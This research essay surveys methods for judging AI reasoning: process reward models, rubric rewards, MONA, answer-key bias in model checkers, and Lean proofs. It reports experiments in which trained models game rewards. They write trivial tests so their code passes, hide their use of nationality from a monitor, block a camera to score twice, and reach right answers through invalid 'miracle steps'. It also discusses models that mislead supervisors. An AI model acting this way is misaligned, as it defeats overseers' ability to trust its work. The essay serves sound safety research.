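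The evidence that PROF improves the reasoning is weaker. Before reinforcement learning, the language model Claude judged that 26% of the 7B model's right answers contained flawed reasoning. In one example, the model tries to find a counterfeit by weighing coins of 1 and 2 grams against coins of 3 and 5 grams, which gives it no information, but it still gives the right number of weighings. Dropping the half of the right answers with the lowest step scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, but dropping half at random would have removed about 50%. After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of right answers with GRPO and 6% with PROF. If the audits before and after training are comparable, outcome reward alone produced most of the reduction in flawed reasoning, which contradicts the paper's claim that outcome reward doesn't reliably improve reasoning.

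Filtering also leaves some pressure to produce solutions that the PRM scores highly. Among solutions with right answers, these are more likely to be kept and to influence the model. However, a solution with a wrong answer can no longer earn a reward through a high PRM score.

In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) use step scores only where outcome reward gives no guidance. If every solution to a problem is wrong, GRPO's relative scores are all zero, so the model learns nothing from the reward. With eight solutions and a 5% chance of success on each, this happens 66% of the time. Before training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model got no reward on 46% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 83% of a harder set.

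VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers. When all the answers are wrong, it adds each step's PRM score to the scores of all later steps, then compares that sum with the average over all steps in the group. The sum is supposed to credit a step for making good later steps possible.

Taking a simple average of the six maths tests on which Agrawal and colleagues report results gives these figures for the smaller model:

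| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, a corrected version of GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Most of VeriGate's gain over the crude product of step scores comes from the gate, which raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's more careful way of crediting steps added only about one more point. Dr. GRPO, which uses no step scores, came within about a point of VeriGate. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6% and GRPO 42.0%.

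Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains. The larger model's 50% gain on AIME was a rise from 6.67% to 10%, or one more problem solved out of 30.

They also prove that VeriGate's relative scores stay the same if all of these sums in a group rise by the same amount or are multiplied by the same positive number. This rules out one way of gaming the PRM, but not padding, which can raise the sums for one solution without changing the others. If step scores are positive, VeriGate's sums would favour the early steps of a padded solution. The gate limits the harm because these sums count only when every answer is wrong.

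### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Neither method does much about flawed solutions that outcome reward accepts. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these solutions in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Four annotators examined solutions with right answers from a small Qwen model trained on outcomes and sorted the invalid reasoning into six types.

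| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then asserting the rule for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct result after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that the largest triangle is equilateral | 18 |
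| Harmless error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Miracle steps suggest that the model already had the answer. Mang and colleagues tested this by having the model answer without reasoning and collecting its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the model had seen many of the problems in training, but the evidence is only a correlation.

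Outcome reward would reinforce such recall as much as a real derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that, on science questions where only the answer counts, guessing an answer and checking whether it fits always earns more reward than giving up. A training experiment should test this conjecture.

Stronger models also gave right answers with invalid reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had only ever solved that way, GPT-5 did so in 4 of 29 cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The rates on ordinary problems are probably lower, because Mang and colleagues chose these to elicit invalid reasoning. The labs have also released several newer models since.

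To reduce these errors, they replaced outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six error types, and scored sample solutions from 0 to 10. They trained a small model to predict these scores and used its predictions as the reward. Because each solution gets a single score, extra steps do not automatically add to the reward.

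The clearest result is on AIME 2024, where Mang and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and valid reasoning. Rubric rewards raised the share of problems solved from 26.7% to 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and skipped conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer solutions with more room for small mistakes.

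The reward still had gaps that a model could exploit with more training: 17.6% of the right answers that scored 10 out of 10 had invalid reasoning. Gemini also wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged whether the final solutions were valid, so a model that learned to satisfy Gemini would look better than it was. Mang and colleagues made this inflation less likely by checking Gemini's verdicts against human ones, finding good agreement and no bias towards the rubric-trained model. They couldn't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of learning from a stronger model, and they tested only maths.

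### The safety argument for judging process

A program can check the answer to a maths problem, but not much of the other work people want from AI. Stuhlmüller and Byun, of Ought, argued in 2022 that outcome measures for such work are always stand-ins for what people want, because nobody can write down a goal like avoiding every side effect people would object to if they understood it. A weak system can raise its score only by doing the work, but a much more capable one might find it easier to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, and training on outcomes would reinforce that. If supervisors instead reward each step because they understand why it helps, the system gets no reward for tampering with the final measurement.

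Dividing a system into parts with sensible names does not ensure that people can understand what each part represents. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess. One of its parts looks like a model of the world, but training adjusts all the parts together to win games, so that part does not have to represent anything a person could recognise.

They were not confident that their approach would prevail. A developer can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end, and such systems had already replaced more structured ones in vision and language. They hoped process-based systems might resist this pressure by rejecting changes that make their parts harder to understand. In a comment on Ought's essay, a reader asked why developers under pressure to improve results would build in such a rule, and suggested that cheap,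 reusable modules were more promising. Another commenter replied that developers have their own reason to care about process, because a system trained only on outcomes may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

A more basic gap in the safety argument is that a supervisor can approve what a model writes without knowing what the model is doing. The model could do a great deal of unseen work before it writes a proposal, and the reward depends only on how the proposal looks, so training favours proposals that look better than they are. This is probably less dangerous than rewarding real-world tampering, but it could still lead the model to mislead the supervisor.

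The model may also acquire goals that nobody rewarded. Predicting what a step will lead to helps a model predict whether a supervisor will approve it, and a model that learns to do this might come to prefer some results over others. As long as those preferences lead to steps that people approve of, training doesn't penalize them. They could cause trouble later, in a situation where the model prefers results that people don't approve of.

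Judging a model's reasoning steps could also make the model much less useful. Suppose a model has read 40 trial reports and proposes writing to the investigators of one trial to ask how they counted withdrawals. This might be the most useful next step, but a supervisor who hasn't read the reports can't easily tell it from many other reasonable requests. If reward depends only on the supervisor's opinion, the model learns to make proposals that sound reasonable, whether or not they move the project forward. Having the supervisor redo most of the work would solve this, but it would take a lot of effort. And a step that is good for reasons no person understands will not earn approval.

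### Rewarding steps by foresight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the safety argument into a training method and tested it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards.

In their method, it learns to choose the action with the highest value of

reward now + approval now,

where approval is the supervisor's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn long plans, but only from steps whose value the supervisor can foresee.

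This differs from adding step rewards to ordinary training, where an early step gets credit for every reward that comes after it. A model can then learn to use one step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. They tested for it in three settings, giving both training methods the same rewards.

In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, and its reward depended on whether the code passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but trivial to pass, so it earned a high reward even though its code did badly on separate tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

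In the second, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without that information, and the same change didn't affect its performance.

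The first model's hidden use of nationality seems to have come from the reward for good decisions rather than from the monitor's penalty. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the result was much the same.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, while the MONA agent pushed in one. Adding noise to the approval made training harder, but the agent still did the task properly within a range.

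The approval has to be a forecast rather than a measurement of later results. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring the result, the hidden use of nationality returned. PRMs trained on rollouts get their labels in much the same way, so by this standard they are a form of outcome supervision, even though they score individual steps. VeriGate also breaks MONA's rule, because it is designed to credit each step with the scores of later ones.

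### What MONA answers and what it leaves open

MONA supports the narrow version of the safety argument. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, for an idealised agent, the method removes any incentive to influence later states and rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the supervisor's approval of its current step, so it may still propose steps that look better than they are. In the programming task, for example, a model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a trick within a single step is usually easier to detect, provided the supervisor keeps the steps small enough to judge.

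They do not claim to solve the problem of unrewarded goals either. Their method removes one reason for a model to learn multi-step tricks, but the model could pursue such tricks for other reasons.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a MONA model will miss good strategies that its supervisors don't understand. But they argue that judging a plan is easier than making one, that the model can explain its proposals, and that supervisors can put a lot of effort into approval during training, even commissioning research on an important step. They acknowledge that explanations, while helping with the missing context, also give the model more opportunity to mislead. A trainer can also let the model learn from the next few rewards instead of only one, which tends to improve performance but also bring back some of the risk.

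The experiments barely test the objection about usefulness. The two experiments with language models had only two steps each, so the supervisor never had to follow a long project. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first.

### Keeping one checker out of training

Training a model against a checker of its reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to the checker, as Baker and colleagues warned in 2025. Farquhar and colleagues compare using a weak monitor in training to breeding antibiotic-resistant bacteria.

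This creates a conflict for anyone who also wants to use the checker to decide which answers to trust. In the earlier example, the checker flags 240 of 300 wrong answers and 70 of 700 right ones, so 8.7% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Suppose the developer trains the model against this checker. Of the 240 wrong answers it used to catch, 160 become right, 40 stay wrong and still get caught, and 40 become wrong in a way the checker misses.

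The model now gives 140 wrong answers instead of 300, and the checker flags far fewer answers. But the checker misses 100 wrong answers, up from 60. If it still flags a tenth of the right ones, 11.4% of the answers it accepts are wrong. Someone who relies on its approval is worse off than before and could not tell this from the checker's scores.

In a real example, Agrawal and colleagues scored solutions from two trained models with the PRM used in training and with Math-Shepherd, a PRM not used in training.

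| Training | Score from the training PRM | Score from the separate PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores as the only reward | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The training PRM rated the first model two and a half times as high as the second, while the separate PRM rated it less than a quarter as high. Both models gave similarly few right answers, so the first model's high score reflected how the training PRM scores reasoning rather than better results. The separate PRM's ratings don't prove that VeriGate's reasoning was better, since that PRM also makes many mistakes, but the disagreement between the two PRMs was enough to show that the first model's high score was misleading.

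A developer who wants to judge answers after training should therefore set aside a separate checker. The developer should not use it to compute the reward, to filter the training data as PROF does, or to choose which version of the model to release, because each of these uses favours work that the checker scores highly. The checker should also rely on different labels or another method, such as a calculation tool or people reading a sample of traces, to avoid missing the same errors as the training checker.

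Holding back the better of two checkers means training with the worse one. On maths problems with known answers, the loss looks small, because most of the improvement in VeriGate came from checking the answer and the step scores added little. The choice is harder for tasks where nobody can check the answer, since the step scores may be the only reward available.

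## Judging reasoning when the correct answer is known

A supervisor who knows the correct answer can sort runs into successes and failures without reading the steps. Knowing the answer also helps with scoring a checker, because a checker that passes a trace with a wrong answer has almost certainly missed an error. It also gives the supervisor a place to start looking for the error. In the trial example, the answer should have been 85%, not 90%. If 6 withdrawals left 85% of the arm, the arm had 40 patients, so a reader can tell without opening the paper that the 60 in step 2 must be wrong.

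Knowing the correct answer helps much less in checking a trace that reaches it. In the version of the example where nobody withdrew, comparing the answers would not have exposed the false line about two arms. A checker that has the answer may therefore seem good at judging reasoning when it is mostly comparing conclusions.

### Giving checkers the answer

Yeadon and colleagues designed their physics study to separate these two abilities. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. The researchers planted no errors in the 237 resulting traces. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer and an error, and 24 had a right answer and an error.

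Eight models then checked the traces, ranging from the small Qwen3-32B to Anthropic's Fable 5. They did so under four main conditions:

1. Blind: the checker got the problem and the trace.
2. Unverified answer: it also got the reference answer, with a warning that this might be wrong.
3. Certified answer: the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct, and warned that a right answer can follow from a false step.
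4. Blind first: the checker got its own blind verdict back along with the certified answer, and could revise the verdict.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed traces a checker flags and the share of sound traces it passes, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| | Blind | Unverified answer | Certified answer | Blind first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.712 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
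| First false step found exactly | 26.1% | 29.1% | 37.9% | 41.8% |
| Flawed traces with right answers flagged (approximate) | 52% | 49% | 44% | 49% |

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 may not reflect better checking of reasoning, because a program that flagged every trace whose answer differed from the reference would have scored 0.888 without reading any steps. It would have caught all 83 flawed traces with wrong answers and missed the 24 with correct answers, with no false alarms.

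Almost all of the improvement in finding errors came from traces with wrong answers. On those, giving checkers the certified answer raised the share they flagged by 29.9 percentage points, to about 95%. On the 24 flawed traces with right answers, the share fell by 8.3 points (95% interval −19.6 to +3.0), which is no evidence of improvement but not firm evidence of harm. Among all traces with right answers, checkers were only slightly better than chance at telling flawed reasoning from sound, with a balanced accuracy of 0.586 without the certified answer and 0.597 with it.

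Giving checkers the certified answer also hid large differences between them. Without it, Fable 5 had a balanced accuracy of 0.844 and Qwen3-32B had 0.528, barely above guessing. With it, they flagged 98.8% and 96.2% of the traces with wrong answers, so they would have scored about equally on a test made up of such traces.

Knowing that a trace contained an error helped checkers notice it, but not locate where it began. With the certified answer, they missed 16.5% of flawed traces, down from 38.3%, but flagged a step after the true first error in 34.7%, up from 20.9%. This is consistent with checkers working backwards from the wrong answer and stopping at the first problem they met, although the experiment can't confirm that they did.

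### What the 24 traces can support

The result for right answers with flawed reasoning is the most relevant to supervision, but it has the weakest evidence. The fall of 8.3 points amounts to two of the 24 traces for an average checker. The lead author also had to settle the labels for 16 of the 24. The people and models who made the labels knew the correct answers, so they may have overlooked other errors behind right answers.

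Most of these errors did little harm. In eight traces, the model made the error in a line of reasoning that it later repaired or dropped. Seven errors concerned claims that the question didn't ask about, and seven were calculation slips that didn't change the result. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for their answer. One of those two questions asked in part whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes down when a player attaches a mute. The model argued instead that an amplitude would go down. Both do, so its answer was right.

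The study has only two examples of a model reaching the right answer by luck, so it can't show how well checkers detect such cases. The broader conclusion, that giving a checker the correct answer makes it seem better at judging reasoning than it is, doesn't depend on these 24 traces, and a second experiment supports it more strongly.

### The swapped-answer test

In the second experiment, Yeadon and colleagues used seven of the eight checkers. They kept each trace the same and changed only the answer labeled as correct in the prompt.

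They took 82 traces with wrong answers and told checkers that each trace's answer was correct. The share of traces flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when checkers were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. Even the best checkers were vulnerable. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the traces when given no answer but only 19.2% when told the wrong answer was correct, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 84.1% to 26.8%.

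The checkers even passed traces in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a checker had identified the exact first error when it judged blind. It passed the trace in 2 of these cases when given the true answer and in 98 when given the false one.

The reverse test used 50 sound traces with right answers. When the prompt listed as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question, checkers flagged the traces 58.0 percentage points more often than when it listed the true answer. Of the 199 new flags, 165 were for a step in the middle of the reasoning instead of the conclusion. A developer who trusted these flags would look for a fault in a correct step.

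Some of this is reasonable. A checker that fully trusts the certified answer has to conclude that a trace with a different answer contains an error, and it was asked on the form to say where. A matching answer is also evidence that the steps are sound, since 45% of all the traces contained an error but only 16% of those with right answers did. But the checkers can't justify inventing a fault in a particular step, or dropping a specific error because the conclusion matches. In both tests the steps were the same as before, so the change in verdicts came from the supplied answer.

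### When the checker can work out the answer

Withholding the reference answer doesn't help much if the checker can easily solve the problem. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) gave nine models maths solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning. To plant the flaws, the researchers removed a fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one. The models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, with only a 3 meaning no flaw.

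The models graded solutions without a reference answer, but every model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems by itself. They rejected at least 97.4% of flawed solutions that reached a wrong answer. Of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, GPT-5 rejected only 51.6%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, rejected 83.4%. The graders' written reasoning suggests that they often solved the problem first and then looked for their own answer in the solution.

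These figures may overstate the problem, because some of the planted flaws are debatable. Sun and colleagues counted an omitted derivation as an error, but Yeadon and colleagues didn't, and models missed deleted steps more than any other flaw. One of the circular solutions is for a problem about a collector who has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites invented principles and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, which Sun and colleagues count as a failure. But the solution also states that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60, which is enough to confirm the answer.

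*Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested judges that used their own answers as references. The judges became better at spotting wrong answers when their own answer was correct, but judged less accurately when it was wrong.

### Outcome bias in people

Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people on the easier school problems. They rejected 80.3% of flawed solutions when the answer was wrong and 74.5% when it was right, so the right answer affected them much less than it affected most of the models. (The models graded harder problems as well, so the comparison favours people somewhat.)

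Outside maths, knowing the outcome can strongly affect how people judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor recommends a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. The doctor had the same information in both versions. Four students said afterwards that they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated decisions with good outcomes higher.

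In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Only 44 people said that outcomes shouldn't count, far fewer than the original study would suggest, and even they gave higher ratings after a success (1.71 against 0.96). Nobody rated the decision without an outcome, so the study doesn't show whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

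The lesson for reasoning traces depends on the task. A good decision about surgery can end badly through chance, but sound reasoning about a well-posed maths problem can't produce a wrong answer. A reader can therefore fairly infer an error from a wrong answer, but a right answer can make the reader too lenient. When an agent acts under uncertainty, a bad outcome can also make the reader too harsh. For example, an agent that first tests the most likely cause of a software fault has acted sensibly even if the cause turns out to be something else.

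Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes are useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A supervisor who can't follow a step is in a similar position and may reasonably let the correct answer influence the verdict, but one who can check the step should judge it without the answer.

### When the answer key is wrong

Ordinary answer keys also contain false answers, which the swapped-answer test used on purpose. Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the reference answer to be wrong or physically meaningless in 16. They corrected the keys of the questions they kept. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, one about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer was based on ten million, but one million is equally standard.

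In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited all 2,500 questions in the collection. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the question or the explanation, so not all 1,143 had wrong answer keys. On the items where the question or answer changed, GPT-5.2 scored 14.4% before the revision and 52.5% after it. Experts made the final decisions, but models helped check the questions and suggest corrections, which may have favoured answers that models tend to give.

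Like hard science questions, database questions can have faulty reference answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of questions that ask a model to write a database query. Experts judged the reference queries without seeing any model's answer, and the estimated share of faulty queries was between 12.2% and 22.8%.

Some checkers defer to a wrong answer key. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, an earlier study by some of the same physicists, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The models' average mark differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks when they had no solution, 8.3% when they had the correct one and 31.6% when they had a false one. The prompt told the models to compare the answer with the solution and to be strict,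 so they were partly following instructions.

Other models ignore the answer key without saying so. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked models whether an answer agreed with a given reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, Llama-3.3-70B often relied on what it already knew, and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 36.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A model that follows the reference this closely does the task correctly, but it also repeats any mistake in the key.

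Reviewing the questions that nearly every model gets wrong is a practical way to find wrong keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a check of 73 multiple-choice statistics questions that flagged those at most one model had answered correctly. A manual review of the flagged questions found two wrong keys. This method can't find a wrong key that the models agree with. Such errors are especially harmful to supervision, because checkers are less likely to notice false reasoning when its false answer matches the key. To look for them, the database audit included a random sample of questions on which the tests had never rejected a model's answer.

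### Judging blind first

A supervisor can use the correct answer without letting it influence every verdict:

1. Give the checker the problem and the trace without the reference answer. Record whether it flags the trace, which step it blames and how confident it is.
2. Reveal the answer and ask for a second verdict. Keep both verdicts.
3. Separate the traces with right answers from those with wrong ones, and report the results for each group. For right answers, report how many flawed traces the checker flagged and how many sound ones it passed.
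4. If the trace disagrees with the key but the checker found no error when it judged blind, check the key as well as the trace.

The direct evidence for this order comes from the blind-first condition in the physics study. Checkers in that condition located the first error exactly in 41.8% of flawed traces, compared with 37.9% for checkers given the certified answer from the start. But they also raised more false alarms, passing 70.5% of sound traces instead of 75.7%. The gain in locating errors is too small to justify the procedure by itself. The better reason to use it is that the first verdict measures what the checker can do without the answer.

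The second verdict shouldn't replace the first, because seeing the answer also leads checkers to withdraw correct flags. Models often change their verdicts just because they are asked again, so Yeadon and colleagues compared these checkers with others that reconsidered without seeing the answer. Seeing it raised the rate at which checkers withdrew their flags by 41.4 points on sound traces, where the flags were wrong, but also by 18.9 points on flawed traces with right answers, where the flags were correct.

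A combined detection rate depends on how many of the flawed traces have wrong answers, so it matters that the rates for right and wrong answers are reported separately. Checkers given the certified answer flagged about 95% of flawed traces with wrong answers and 44% of those with right ones. The combined rate was 84% because most of the flawed traces had wrong answers. Only the 44% rate applies to a system that has already discarded every wrong answer.

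Step 1 can't stop a checker from working out the answer itself, as the models in Sun and colleagues' study did. A developer can measure how much this matters by including flawed solutions that reach the right answer in the test. Repeating the swapped-answer test on a sample of traces would also show how much the checker's second verdict depends on the reference answer.

### How much the answer helps with each purpose

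Knowing the correct answer helps most with repairing a decomposition, because the developer can check whether each change raised accuracy. It helps less with finding the faulty step, as the small gains on TraceElephant showed. If the answer key is wrong, the developer may also try to repair a program that was working. Runs that succeed by luck can hide a fault that will cause failures later, so some of the successful traces are worth reading too.

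Knowing the answer helps with catching errors during a run mainly beforehand, when the developer tests the checker and sets its threshold. A live system that already had the answer would rarely need to finish the run. Scores from tests that supply the answer are therefore a poor guide to live performance. Yeadon and colleagues found that balanced accuracy was 0.796 when checkers saw finished traces with the certified answer, but 0.614 when they saw one step at a time, without the answer or any later steps. Checking step by step also gave them more chances to raise false alarms, so not all of the difference comes from the missing answer.

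Someone with a reliable answer key can check a final answer against it, and needs to read the steps only to reuse the argument. In practice, people ask models questions because they don't know the answers, so known answers help indirectly. A developer can use past questions with known answers to measure how often answers with a given score are right.

Known answers make it easy to reward results in training and to label steps with rollouts. Training with them can still reward bad reasoning, because solutions with miracle steps also end in the right answer. Labels from reading the steps may have the same weakness if the annotator or model judge knows the answer, as Lightman and colleagues' annotators did. A trainer who wants to reward sound reasoning in solutions with right answers should collect the step labels before showing the annotator or judge the answer.

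## Judging reasoning when the correct answer is unknown

Reppert and colleagues write that without the correct answer, a supervisor can judge a process only "by its own logic and consistency". Taken literally, this means a supervisor could not catch the mistake in the trial example, because every line follows from the one before and the error is in the premise that the trial has two arms.

But a supervisor can discover that step 2 is false without knowing that the answer is 85%, by looking up the number of arms in the paper. The claim is therefore too narrow when a document, calculation or experiment can settle whether a step is true. It is closer to the truth for steps that nothing outside the trace can settle, such as a judgement about which considerations matter most in a policy decision.

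### Sources and calculations

To check a claim against a source, a supervisor has to find the passage that is supposed to support it, confirm that the passage is in the source, and judge whether it supports the claim. An ordinary program can do the second step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Bhat, 2026) describes a system in which every piece of text that enters the program has to be an exact copy of a span of its source, so a model can't insert text it made up.

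A similar rule would help in the trial example. The program could require a quotation for every number that the model didn't calculate. The selected paragraph would pass because it is an exact copy. The claim about two arms would fail unless the model found a sentence to quote, but it might quote an irrelevant one, such as "patients attended two clinics". A person or another model would still have to judge whether the quotation is relevant.

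Bhat separates checks that guarantee a property from checks that only catch some violations of it. One component of the system expands terms in a text using a fixed dictionary. A program can confirm that the original words remain in order and that every insertion comes from the dictionary. This guarantees that the model invented nothing, though it may have expanded the wrong terms. No program can similarly guarantee that a list of sub-tasks covers everything the user asked for.

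A supervisor can easily redo calculations, and can run code to see what it does. But correct arithmetic can start from a wrong number, and a program that passes its tests may fail on other inputs.

None of these checks catches an omission. A literature review can quote five favourable trials accurately and leave out three unfavourable ones. A source can also be wrong. Ought suggested splitting the question of whether to trust a search result into smaller ones, such as whether the author is an expert in the field. That helps, but the supervisor then has more judgements to make instead of a fact to look up.

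### What a formal proof check covers

Mathematics allows the strictest check. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a mathematician or a model writes a proof as code. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so nobody has to know beforehand whether the theorem is true. Lean's creator, de Moura, points out that users have to trust only a small core, called the kernel, and can export a proof and check it with separate software.

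In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The release is a good test of how well a supervisor can judge reasoning without an answer key, because these were research problems. A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, expects people to find further errors.

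The two manuscripts that depend on the earlier result show the same danger as the trial example, but they are much harder to check. A reader who asked only whether their conclusions followed from that result could have approved both.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI withdrew did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. This is only weak evidence that the code kept errors out, because the three withdrawals came from a single error. Even three independent errors would all fall among the 55% of manuscripts without code about 17% of the time by chance.

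Even when a paper comes with Lean code, Lean may also not have checked its main result. The blog's author counted 290 theorems with code and found that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. Manuscript 194, for example, is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4, a weaker result. OpenAI had supplied code with the papers but had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

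Even when the code states a main theorem, the statement may not mean what the reader thinks. Someone could turn the trial example into the theorem that if 120 patients are divided equally between two arms and 6 leave one arm, then 90% of that arm remains. Lean would accept a proof of it because the theorem is true, but the false claim about the trial is now an assumption. In an extreme case, a statement might assume that a number is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, so Lean would accept a proof of any conclusion about it.

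A reader therefore has to check the formal statement and the definitions it uses, but can leave the proof to Lean, which saves a great deal of work when the proof is long. Lean's check also has smaller gaps. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof, so a file can compile even though a proof is incomplete. Lean has also had a bug that affected its soundness, which is one reason to check an important proof with separate software. Xena recommends testing AI-written code for problems of this kind before relying on it, and says nobody has yet done so systematically for OpenAI's collection.

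Formal checking used to take too much work to be practical for most research. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) cites a rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes 40 hours. Assuming that a research page takes 20 times as long, he estimated that formalising a 166-page paper by OpenAI would take 132,800 hours, but OpenAI did it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between a person's working hours and elapsed time on an unstated number of computers, but the time required has clearly fallen a great deal.

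### Labels from a proof assistant

Most proofs are still in ordinary language, and a supervisor may want a checker that can read them directly. Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, used Lean to produce training labels for one. Their method works like this:

1. A Claude model receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step consists of ordinary prose and the Lean code that carries it out. The model gets no feedback from Lean, because it would then repair or hide the mistakes that the researchers want to label.
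2. Lean checks the code. If it rejects the proof, the failure points to a particular step.
3. Another model call decides whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code, and may repair a syntax error once. If Lean accepted the proof, this call checks that the prose says the same thing as the code.
4. The steps before the first mathematical error get the label "correct". That step and all later ones get "incorrect".

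This gave 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps, and no person labelled any of them. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to label the steps from the prose alone. The reward for a flawed proof was

0.7 × (share of correct steps labelled correct) × (share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect) + 0.3 if the overall verdict is right.

If steps 5 and 6 of a six-step proof are wrong and the model flags only step 6, it gets 0.7 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. Multiplying the two shares prevents a model from getting the first part by giving every step the same label.

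The table compares this checker with the untrained model and with one trained in the same way on PRM800K, the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected.

| Test | Untrained | Human labels | Labels from Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench: every step labelled correctly | 48.2% | 60.3% | 74.7% |
| Hard2Verify: balanced accuracy | 37.1% | 63.1% | 72.8% |
| IMO-GradingBench: balanced accuracy | 53.8% | 57.0% | 66.4% |
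| PRMBench: first error found | 42.5% | 43.3% | 47.4% |
| ProcessBench: F1 | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

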